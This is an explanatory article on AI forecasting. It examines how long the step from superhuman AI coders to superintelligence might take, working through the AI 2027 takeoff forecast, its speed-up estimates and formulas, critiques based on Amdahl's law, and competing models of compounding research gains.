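# Does superhuman AI coding lead to superintelligence? The gap between the two milestones in AI forecasting

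## The two milestones and the argument that links them

AI forecasters often distinguish two milestones. One is a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding tasks of AI research as well as the best human coder, but much faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The other is superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The period from the full automation of coding to superintelligence is called takeoff, and forecasters disagree about how long it would last.

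Much of the debate goes back to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the scenario, put the median length of takeoff at about a year, with wide error margins. The group has revised its views several times since. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that an AI able to do all of AI research would probably arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts concern different milestones and depend a good deal on how the forecasters word each one.

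### The ladder

Kokotajlo and Lifland set out a sequence of four milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, added an easier milestone at the start and another just before the last.

| Milestone | What the AI must do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace an AI company's whole coding staff, using 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman coder | Run as 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers, each doing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's top coder, on 5% of its computing power |
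| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including the choice of what to study |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

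A company with 1,000 human researchers, for example, has a superhuman coder once it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30,000 agents, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best human coder would. The speedup refers to how quickly tasks are finished, not how fast the AI types or reasons, and Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude time spent waiting for experiments to run. They compare the number of agents with the staff the company would have had without automation, because otherwise it could get closer to the threshold by cutting staff. The tasks are writing the code for experiments, running it and watching for problems. The definition excludes thinking up experiments and deciding which to run first.

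The automated coder is a less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) framed it as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This test compares AI alone with people alone. A company could pass it and still do better with both, because its engineers might catch mistakes that the AI missed. A takeoff measured from the automated coder therefore starts earlier and lasts longer than one measured from the superhuman coder, even if superintelligence arrives on the same day.

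The definition of the superhuman AI researcher has changed too. In April 2025, the AI had to work 30 times faster than the best human researcher, and the company had to be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it had human researchers. Since December 2025, the AI has only had to match what the company would achieve if all its researchers were as good as its best. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues describe this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Because the new bar is lower, dates forecast for this milestone in 2026 aren't directly comparable with those forecast under the April 2025 definition.

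### Twice the gap

Two rungs depend on an AI exceeding the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure that gap in the value of a researcher's work, on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher at a company is worth four median ones, the gap is two doublings, so a superintelligent AI researcher must be four doublings above the best human, which makes it worth sixteen of the best. In general, if the best researcher is worth *k* median researchers, the AI must be worth *k*² of the best. Plain subtraction would set a much lower bar. In the same example, the gap would be three median researchers, so the AI would need to be worth only six more than the best, for a total of ten median researchers, or two and a half of the best.

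The AI Futures Project later switched to standard deviations. One imagines drawing researchers without end from the process that produced the company's staff, as if from parallel Earths, finds the percentile at which the AI would fall, and converts that percentile into standard deviations, *s*, with the normal curve. The AI qualifies when

*s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × (*s*(best) − *s*(median)).

If the best researcher is one in a thousand, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be about 9.3 standard deviations above it, a level that roughly one in 10²⁰ people would reach. The two scales agree if the value of researchers' work follows a lognormal distribution, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, because each standard deviation then multiplies the value by the same factor. Neither scale has any human data at that level, so the bar has to be extrapolated from the spread of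 human ability rather than measured with a test.

For superintelligence, the same comparison covers virtually all cognitive tasks, so it must be clear who counts as the median professional. The AI Futures Project imagines that everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the job in question, and uses the median of that group. It defines "virtually all" as 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States, which the AI must be able to take over after three months' preparation with the resources of a large technology company.

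### What follows from the definitions

The higher milestones on the ladder imply the lower ones almost by definition. An AI that far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task exceeds them at AI research, and an AI that does all of AI research also does the coding. The lower milestones don't imply the higher ones, because the definition of a superhuman coder does not require skill at choosing research questions, let alone at law, medicine or diplomacy. In *Timelines Forecast*, another companion to *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) expect the first superhuman coder to judge research at least as well as the median researcher at a leading AI company, but they note that the definition does not require this. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for the same scenario, put its research judgement at the 25th percentile.

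In their main case, a company has a superhuman coder but no superhuman researcher, so elite human scientists direct large teams of coding agents. They also give some weight to the possibility that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, because coding was the last skill AI mastered. The definitions allow a gap of zero or fifty years, so if the gap is short, something else must make it short.

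### How AI companies make progress

AI improves through hardware, which provides more computing power, and through software, meaning better algorithms and data for turning that power into capability. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so a company that doubles both has four times the effective compute. People who expect a fast takeoff base their argument on software progress, because a company can start using a better algorithm almost immediately, while new chip designs take a long time to reach mass production.

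Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also use chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch a typical month in which a company uses most of its computing power for one big training run and divides the rest among its teams, who test many ideas at a tiny scale and then test the promising ones at larger scales. Experiment compute is the computing power available for these experiments. How much a team learns from it depends on research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

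The research speed-up, which *AI 2027* called the progress multiplier, is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI than without it, assuming it adds little hardware in either case. If the company would need five weeks without AI to make the progress it makes in one week with AI, the research speed-up is five. The speed-up in coding can be many times larger than this, and the speed-up in AI progress as a whole also depends on hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to growth in training compute. By that estimate, a tenfold research speed-up would make overall AI progress only about 5.5 times faster if hardware kept growing as before.

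Forecasters often track AI coding skill by the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. For example, an AI with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80 per cent of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Forecasters can follow the trend in time horizons, but they don't agree on what horizon a superhuman coder would need. In the same 2025 document, Lifland's central estimate was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. One difficulty is that the test tasks are tidier than a company's work, which can involve codebases of half a million lines, vague instructions without tests to check the result, and several projects that must fit together. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted whether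 any finite horizon would correspond even to an automated coder, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

### Three causal links

The argument is that superhuman coding would lead to superintelligence by speeding up AI research. Faster research would produce an AI that does all of the research and then improves itself. That AI, or one it builds, would then become superhuman at everything else.

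The first step in the argument is that faster coding speeds up AI research. Research teams today alternate between writing code and running experiments. A superhuman coder would write the code in almost no time, so the next experiment could start soon after the last one ended, and the coder could catch bugs before a run wasted computing time. The team would still have to wait for results, discuss them and decide what to try next. For this reason Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding about a hundred times faster would speed up software research only about five times. If research barely sped up at all, AI would improve at roughly its old pace. Superintelligence might still come, perhaps soon, but superhuman coding would not be the cause.

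It is harder to picture how AI would go from speeding up research to doing all of it, because it would still lack research taste, the ability to judge which directions are worth pursuing. Tests can quickly show that a program is wrong, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction is good. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the possibility that new training environments might teach research taste, with or without a large increase in computing power. They also consider that good research might require learning from far less data than coding does, which would take a new scientific idea to achieve. In that case humans would keep choosing the experiments, fast AI coders would carry them out, and human judgement would limit the speed of research.

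If an AI takes over all of AI research, its improvements to the software make it a better researcher, which helps it find further improvements. Whether each round comes faster than the last depends on whether its research ability grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, full automation of research leads to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips, so the company has fully automated research but not yet superintelligence.

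The remaining step is from AI research to everything else. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that much of the skill would carry over, especially if the AI trained in environments meant to teach general skills. Even if the AI researcher lacked some skills, it could build a system that had them all. But building such a system requires a way to tell good performance from bad. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if nobody can readily judge an AI's output on a subjective task, it is unclear how any research organisation, automated or not, could quickly improve that output. Much other work would then still need human experts, even though an AI was better than anyone at designing AI.

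Many versions of the argument start partway along this chain. *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), by the blogger thezvi, argues that a company with a superhuman AI researcher can use it to build better AIs, and so quickly ends up with AI that outdoes experts at everything. In the lectures *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, warns that once AI automates AI research, billions of agents better than the best humans at almost everything could soon follow. Because both arguments start from automated AI research rather than automated coding, someone could accept them in full and still expect a long wait after coding is automated, if AI were slow to acquire research taste.

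The oldest version of the argument starts with an even more capable machine. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good assumed this general ability from the start, whereas the modern argument has to show that a superhuman coder would lead to it by helping to design its successors.

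### An average coder or one without weak spots

People who agree about the technology can still disagree about the length of the gap, because they interpret the first milestone differently. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* took the milestones to cover roughly what someone with the matching job title does. Building an AI model also involves other work, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and the post expected some of this work to be hard to automate. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, would then limit the overall speed-up. If a tenth of the work stays at its old pace, the whole process cannot become more than ten times faster, and *AI 2027* relied on speed-ups far beyond that.

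Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest skill among those that could hold up the work. On this reading, a superhuman coder must beat every research engineer at every pure engineering task, and a superhuman AI researcher must beat human researchers even at the task that would otherwise become the bottleneck. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic accepted the point and concluded that milestones this demanding may take longer to reach, but that once an AI has reached one, Amdahl's law is no longer a reason to expect little acceleration from it.

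Suppose that AI beats the best coders on average in 2027, but does not beat them at one kind of task, such as finding faults in huge training runs, until 2029, and that superintelligence arrives in 2030. The gap is three years by the average standard and one year by the weakest-skill standard, even though superintelligence arrives at the same time in both cases. The written definitions do not quite settle which standard applies. Kokotajlo and Lifland require the thirtyfold speed only "on average", which sounds lenient, but Lifland and Jurkovic add a much stricter requirement that the AI handle coding tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise. Taken literally, the weakest-skill standard is too strict, because an AI could be worse than people at a few tasks that do not slow the work and still leave human engineers with nothing useful to add.

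Lifland gives a reason to think that the strict standard brings the milestones close together. A coding project that takes a person months has few intermediate results to check and often has vague goals, so an AI that masters such projects has coped with much the same difficulties that make other work hard to automate. According to the follow-up post, a superhuman coder would therefore have to be close to a general intelligence. In this argument coding is evidence of general ability, whereas in the three links of the causal argument it is a tool for producing that ability.

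People have inferred general ability from one hard skill before. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching some 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing else. It played at that level without the broad intelligence that people need to do so. Coding projects that last for months may be harder to complete without broad intelligence, but the case is a reason for caution about any claim that a task is too hard for a narrow system. It has little force against the three causal links, because a coding system, unlike a chess program, can help design the next AI.

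## The case that superintelligence follows within about a year

If AI coders help to design their successors, the length of the gap depends on how much work remains and how much they speed it up. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated both in their takeoff forecast of April 2025, the most detailed case for a short gap. They assumed that a company gets a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, and their median estimate for when it would reach superintelligence was April 2028, thirteen months later.

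They were predicting a software intelligence explosion, in which better software accelerates AI progress on a fixed stock of chips. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's drafts, explained the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics expect takeoff to last decades because they think AI needs more chips before it can get much smarter, and more chips need factories, so each round of improvement depends on the wider economy. Alexander answered that smarter researchers get more out of the chips they already have. He granted that experiments need chips too, but thought many small gains would remain even with the chips fixed, if only because the same researchers would think faster. He expected these gains to compound into a takeoff of roughly a year.

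The story's dates did not come from the forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland recalled that the forecast's estimates influenced the spacing of the milestones. The team changed little else, he said, because rewriting the story around a faster or slower takeoff would have taken a lot of work. The story reaches superintelligence in December 2027, four months before the forecast's median.

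### Human work divided by a speed-up

The method starts with a thought experiment. A company has just built a superhuman coder, but its researchers may not use it. They have to reach the next milestone with no new colleagues, no new chips and no training run bigger than the one that produced the coder. The time they would need is the length of the step in human-only years. Kokotajlo and Lifland then account for the AI's help by dividing that time by the research speed-up, which grows as the AI improves.

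| Step | Human-only years (80% interval) | Research speed-up, from start to end of step | Median calendar time | Median date of arrival (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), plus a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
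| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

Suppose that a step takes *H* human-only years and that the speed-up rises exponentially, from *m*₁ to *m*₂, as the work gets done. Each small piece of work takes its human-only time divided by the speed-up at that point. Adding up the pieces gives the calendar time:

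*T* = (*H* / *m*₁) × (1 − *m*₁/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

For the step from coder to AI researcher, *H* is 4, *m*₁ is 5 and *m*₂ is 25, so *T* is 0.8 × 0.8 / 1.61, or about 0.40 years. The same formula gives 0.30 years for the step to a superintelligent AI researcher and 0.16 years for the step to superintelligence, both of which match the published medians. The published figure for the first step is lower than 0.40 partly because it includes a 15 per cent chance of no gap, which lowers the median to about 3.4 human-only years, and these take 0.34 calendar years.

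The three published medians sum to about nine months, but the median for the total is thirteen. The distributions are lopsided because each step has a small chance of taking very long. The chance that at least one step does is larger, which pushes the median of the total above the sum of the medians.

The short gap depends heavily on the speed-up continuing to rise. The human-only years in the table add up to 118. If the speed-up stayed at 5, the work would take about 24 years. If it rose to 25 and stayed there, the work would take about five years, nearly four of them on the final step.

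As ideas get harder to find, a researcher who works 25 times as fast may not keep making discoveries 25 times as fast. The method accounts for this in the human-only years, which grow from 4 to 95 partly because the easy discoveries run out. The speed-up compares AI-assisted researchers with unaided ones at the same stage of knowledge, and Lifland said in the AXRP interview that this justifies dividing the human-only years by the speed-up. The group's separate forecast of when coding would be automated did not account for diminishing returns in this way, which he acknowledged was an error.

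### Where the human-only years come from

The figure of 4 years for the step from coder to AI researcher is based on a judgement about which research skills a superhuman coder would still lack and how hard they would be to teach. The 15 per cent is the estimated probability that it would lack none of them.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used a formula to estimate the step to a superintelligent AI researcher. They assumed that each doubling of the total effort ever spent on AI research multiplies the value of an AI's own research work by a fixed amount. They estimated that this total would be about 10 years of research at the 2025 pace when an AI matched the company's median researcher, and that humans would need another 5 years to get from there to a superhuman AI researcher. That step, from the median researcher's level to the best's, therefore multiplies total effort by 1.5, from 10 years to 15.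 The next step, to a superintelligent AI researcher, is twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34. The difference is the 19 years in the table.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on the 5 years between a median and a superhuman researcher, a figure to which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80 per cent interval of 1 to 25. The formula gives 2.3 human-only years for the step to a superintelligent AI researcher if the figure is 1, and about 390 if it is 25, which nearly reproduces the interval in the table. The central estimate also assumes generous returns, with 50 per cent more effort making research about five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that this was at the high end of the estimates by Tom Davidson, who had modelled takeoff in 2023.

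They measured the last step in jumps the size of the one from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. They guessed that the AI would need a bit less than one jump to get far enough ahead of the best people in the whole field, rather than at one company. They guessed that extending its lead from AI research to every other cognitive task would take about another half jump, assuming that most skill at AI research carries over to other work. They rounded the total up to 1.5 jumps, with an interval of 0.3 to 7.5. The formula gives about 80 human-only years with the median inputs, and their simulation, which drew from the full range of each input, gave a median of 95.

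### How a superhuman coder would make research five times as fast

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the fivefold speed-up by guessing what a research team could do if coding took almost no time.

| What changes | Guessed effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation: the company concentrates its chips on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Smaller experiments: teams find versions of their tests that need less computing power | 1.2 to 2 times |
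| Less waste: the AI catches bugs before a run, watches the run and stops it early | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Fancier experiments: each run tests more variables or rules out more explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Lack of diversity: copies of one AI have the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

The largest of these comes from letting a company concentrate on its best ideas. AI companies run several projects at once, so that one team's experiments can use the chips while another team writes code. If a company gave its best team all the chips instead of a fifth of them, the chips would often sit idle while that team wrote code, and Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the team would become only about 1.5 times as fast. With a superhuman coder, the same team could keep all the chips busy and go about five times as fast.

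Multiplying the guesses gives a speed-up of 5.8, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.4 to 10. That interval treats the guesses as independent, but someone who is too optimistic about one is probably too optimistic about the rest. The speed-up is 1.9 if every guess is at its low end and 18 if every guess is at its high end.

Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5. They thought the true figure might be higher, because they had left out the coder's ability to build richer training environments and any help it might give in choosing experiments. But when they extended the same procedure to the superhuman AI researcher, they got a number they did not believe.

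### From 25 to 2,000

They estimated that number at 417, with a 90 per cent interval of 130 to 1,900. To get it, they multiplied the coder's fivefold gain by the further gains an AI researcher would bring, including 2 to 8 times from having many more minds choosing experiments and 1.5 to 5 times from those minds being better at it.

They put more trust in two estimates that drew on surveys. One begins with a company whose human researchers suddenly work 30 times as fast but have no more chips than before, so that each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll on Slack, six AI safety researchers had said how fast they would progress with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 60 per cent of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent, because researchers at leading AI companies depend more on computing power.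 They calculated that a thirtyfold cut would leave 22 per cent, so the faster researchers would make progress about 7 times as fast. (The formula they give comes to 26 per cent, which would make it nearly 8.)

They then adjusted the 7 to describe a workforce of AI researchers:

- They multiplied by 3 because the company would also have 30 times as many researchers, who could watch every experiment and plan each one with more care.
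- They multiplied by 2.5 because every AI would be as good as the company's best researcher.
- They roughly halved the result because the AIs would mostly be copies of one another.

The result was 26, with a 90 per cent interval of 8 to 139.

The 2.5 came from their own small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best rather than the median. They had guessed a factor of 4, and the median of the eight answers was 6.25. A real company already has a mix of abilities, so they counted half of that improvement on a logarithmic scale by taking the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5.

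The other survey-based estimate used interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers for overall AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a typical value of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the typical value, because only about half of AI progress comes from software, then multiplied by 2.5 for the quality of the researchers, which gave 24. The two estimates nearly agreed, so Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25.

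The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 from eight friends. Without that factor, both come to about 10. If the speed-up from AI researchers were 10, and the later speed-ups fell proportionally, to 100 and 800, the three steps would take about 1.7 years in all, instead of the 0.86 years the formula gives with the published numbers.

For the higher milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from the spread among human researchers. According to their survey, differences in research taste alone would make a company of the best researchers 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so they multiplied 25 by 10 to get 250. For superintelligence, they multiplied by another 8, which they had reduced from a larger figure to allow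 for diminishing returns.

They defended extrapolating so far by pointing out that even the best researchers seemed to differ widely in ability. If humans were close to the limit of what is possible, one would expect many top people to be about equally good. They suspected that the limit for AI was much further off still, since engineers can vary a mind's size and learning method in ways that human biology can't. But they compared themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea, finds that it gets too deep to stand, and wonders how deep it is miles from the shore.

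### How much rests on judgement

In the five-person survey, participants estimated separate gains from debugging experiments before running them, running smaller ones and so on. Multiplied together, those gains had a typical value of 14, nearly three times the 5 they gave when asked for the total directly. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of the superhuman coder's speed-up comes entirely from a similar list of separate gains. If it is too high by the same proportion, the speed-up is about 2, and the step to a superhuman AI researcher takes nearly nine months instead of five.

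The six-person poll is just as fragile. The answers ranged from 20 to 100 per cent of current pace, and extending them to a thirtyfold cut gives values from 3 to 30, compared with 7 in the forecast. The two forecasters also disagreed about the 7, which Lifland wanted to raise to about 10 because AIs do not sleep and Kokotajlo preferred to keep. They did not have time to both estimate every number in the model, so each chose some of them, and they described the result as closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

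The simulation leaves out two important things. It includes no growth in computing power, which makes the forecast too slow, especially when takeoff lasts for years and the company would have time to buy chips. It also uses fixed values for the speed-ups, so the published intervals reflect only uncertainty about how many years the work would take humans alone. If the speed-ups for coders and AI researchers were at the low ends of their ranges, 3.4 and 8, the step from coder to researcher would take about 0.8 years instead of 0.4.

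*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objected that the forecast chains together many intuitive guesses, each depending on the one before, so the final date deserves much less confidence than any single guess. It called the model forthright, thorough and useful as a framework for new evidence, but not strong evidence for superintelligence in any particular year. In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt suggested that the critic's real disagreement was with the human-only years, and the critic agreed. Projects usually take longer than planned, which could make the estimates of human-only years too short. It matters less for the speed-ups, because delays would affect both humans and AIs. One of the forecasters replied that this was a reasonable criticism to the extent that their method resembled planning, though he thought the forecast already took the bottlenecks into account.

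In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, which they considered unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Lifland told AXRP that estimating the human-only years was the method's biggest weakness, since it is hard even to know how to ask anyone about them. Researchers can say from experience how much a chip shortage would slow their work, but nobody has experience of improving a superhuman AI researcher without its help.

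### Forecasters who expected a longer gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, about two of the steps. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, with an interval from zero to 2.1 years. Three of them gave a median of one year from there to a superintelligent AI researcher, assuming the superhuman researcher arrived in 2027. Their medians for the two steps add up to about a year and a half, compared with 0.6 years in the main forecast.

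These forecasters estimated that the step to a superintelligent AI researcher would take 11.5 years if only humans did the work, fewer than the 19 in the main forecast, but they expected the step to take about three times as long on the calendar. Their medians imply an average speed-up of about 12 over that step, compared with about 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland's. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about how much AI would speed up research. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, gave FutureSearch's reasons for expecting everything to happen much later. They argued that AI research depends on experiments that can take weeks or months to give results, and that researchers need to know a great deal about their organisation and the outside world to make good decisions. They also doubted that many companies would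 devote most of their resources to AI for internal use when they could sell products to consumers.

All of these figures assume a superhuman coder in March 2027, which few of the people involved considered the central case. In a reply to *Comments on AI 2027*, a post on LessWrong, one of the scenario's authors explained that 2027 was roughly each forecaster's most likely single year for the superhuman coder, but not their median. The FutureSearch median was 2033. An early date for the coder is a reason to expect a short gap. Lifland argued on AXRP that if companies automate coding soon, they will have done it with relatively little computing power and research, which suggests that the later milestones won't need much more either. If the coder arrives in 2033, the same reasoning points to a longer gap, so one cannot simply add a year to the later date.

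### Room for a very long gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that getting from superhuman coders to superintelligence would most likely take less than a year. By their own numbers, the chance of that is closer to even, and there is a substantial chance of a much longer wait. Their 80 per cent interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so in at least a tenth of the simulations it does not arrive this century.

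A single pessimistic input is enough to turn a takeoff of months into one of decades. The forecasters' central estimate is that humans would need 5 years to get from a median AI researcher to a superhuman one, and with that value the step from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence takes about seven weeks. If humans would instead need 25 years, the top of the forecasters' interval, the formulas put that later step at about 18,000 years of human-only research. It would then last about 30 years, even with research going 250 to 2,000 times as fast.

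The published chart doesn't show this because it ends in the early 2030s, where the curve seems to reach zero. The chance in any one later year is below 1 per cent, but there are many later years, according to a reply to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Kokotajlo and Lifland also give an upper end of 56 years for the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, which seems to be a mistake because their upper date for that milestone is 2034. Their upper estimate of 380 human-only years works out at about six calendar years, so the figure should probably be 5.6.

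Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the upper estimate for the last step, a million human-only years, was probably too high. They still found it conceivable that progress from software alone would slow dramatically before superintelligence if the company never got more chips. In practice, a company stuck for years would buy more chips, so the conditions behind the upper estimate are unlikely to last.

Lifland's later estimates have a similar shape but cover a longer period. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would follow within three. By the time of the AXRP interview, his median was about two years, with a 20 per cent chance of more than about ten. Some of the difference from the 2025 forecast arises because the later estimates count from the automated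 coder, which is an easier milestone.

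## The case that the outcome depends on compounding research gains

Lifland's estimates grew longer partly because his group came to doubt that AI research would accelerate by itself once AI did all of it. That acceleration requires the AI's research ability to grow faster than new ideas get harder to find, and the group's newer model expresses this comparison as a formula.

### The condition for acceleration

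In the December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, whether progress accelerates depends on two numbers, *M* and *β*. When a company's software becomes ten times as efficient, so that one chip does what ten used to do, the amount of research its AIs do in a year is multiplied by 10^*M*. If *M* is 0.3, their output doubles, because 10^0.3 is about 2. *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. To make its software ten times as efficient again, the company must multiply the total research it has ever done by 10^*β*. If *β* is 0.3, that total has to double.

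Let *S* stand for software efficiency and *R* for accumulated research. Then *R* is proportional to *S*^*β*, and the research done each year is proportional to *S*^*M*. Dividing the year's research by the total gives the percentage growth rate of *R*, which is therefore proportional to *S*^*M* / *S*^*β*. Software efficiency grows at 1/*β* times that rate, so

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(*M* − *β*).

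If *M* equals *β*, the exponent is zero and software improves by the same percentage every year. If *M* is larger, the growth rate rises as the software improves, even without new chips. If *M* is smaller, the growth rate falls.

Lifland's median inputs, an *M* of 0.248 and a *β* of 0.315, imply that software progress would slow down. Software ten times as efficient would raise research output by a factor of 1.77, but the next tenfold gain would need 2.07 times as much accumulated research, so it would take about 17 per cent longer than the last one.

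The group usually states the result in doublings of the research speed-up. The speed-up grows with *S*^*M*, so it doubles whenever *S* grows by a factor of 2^(1/*M*). Over that stretch the growth rate of *S* changes by a factor of 2^(1 − *β*/*M*), which means that each doubling takes

*b* = 2^(*β*/*M* − 1)

times as long as the one before. With Lifland's medians, *b* is 1.2.

A small difference in *b* has little effect at first but a large one later. Suppose the first doubling of the research speed-up takes six months.

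| Each later doubling takes | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long | 13 months | 17 months | 19 months |
| The same time | 18 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 times as long | 22 months | 3.7 years | 13 years |

Ten doublings multiply the speed-up by about a thousand. The 2025 takeoff forecast had the speed-up rise from 5 to 2,000, which is between eight and nine doublings. Over that many doublings, the gap could be a year and a half or most of a decade, depending on *b*. If superintelligence were only three doublings away, the gap would be under two years either way. The length of the first doubling matters just as much, because every figure in the table is proportional to it.

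In the top row, the doubling times shrink so fast that, taken literally, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months. Real software must reach some limit before then. The AI Futures Model includes such a limit, and its simulations level off as AI approaches it.

### Forethought's estimates

Davidson, who had earlier developed the argument for a software intelligence explosion with Daniel Eth, expresses the condition as a single number, *r*. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, he and Houlden simulated a company whose AIs do all of its research while its stock of chips stays fixed. The thinking available for research grows in proportion to software quality. How much this helps depends on how fast the easy ideas run out and how much researchers working in parallel get in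 each other's way. The number *r* combines both effects, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. In the notation above, *r* is *M* divided by *β*, so the two conditions are the same.

Their simulation needs two more inputs. One is how much software research speeds up when AI takes it over, which sets the length of the first doubling. The other is how far software can improve before it reaches fundamental limits. Returns get worse as software approaches those limits, so a company could start with *r* above 1, accelerate for a while and then slow down before reaching superintelligence.

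Davidson and Houlden estimated *r* mainly from how quickly the computing power AI needs to reach a given performance has fallen. They then raised the estimate because better algorithms also let a company do new things with its existing chips, which that record doesn't capture. They let *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They thought the explosion was about 60 per cent likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent likely to compress more than ten years into that time.

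Lifland's median inputs imply an *r* of 0.79, which is not far from 1.2 but is on the other side of the threshold. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about three years at an *r* of 1.2 and thirteen years at 0.79. Nobody can measure *r* accurately enough to rule out either value. In the years covered by the historical record, companies added researchers and chips at the same time, so estimating *r* requires a judgment about how much of the progress came from each.

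The AI Futures Project also objects to how Davidson and Houlden measure improvements, which is by converting each one into an equivalent number of extra parallel workers. Lifland and Kokotajlo find this unnatural because they expect the main gain to come from AIs that choose better experiments, which is hard to express as a larger number of mediocre ones.

### A model built around research taste

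The AI Futures Model gives research taste the central role because, once coding is automated, the supply of computing power for experiments limits research. Further improvements in coding then help less and less. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep helping even when the number of experiments hardly grows.

The group estimated *b* from three inputs: how much more valuable the best researcher's experiments are than the median researcher's, how quickly an AI's taste improves as its effective compute grows, and how fast ideas get harder to find. If the best researchers are far ahead of the median, and AIs move through that range quickly, *M* is large.

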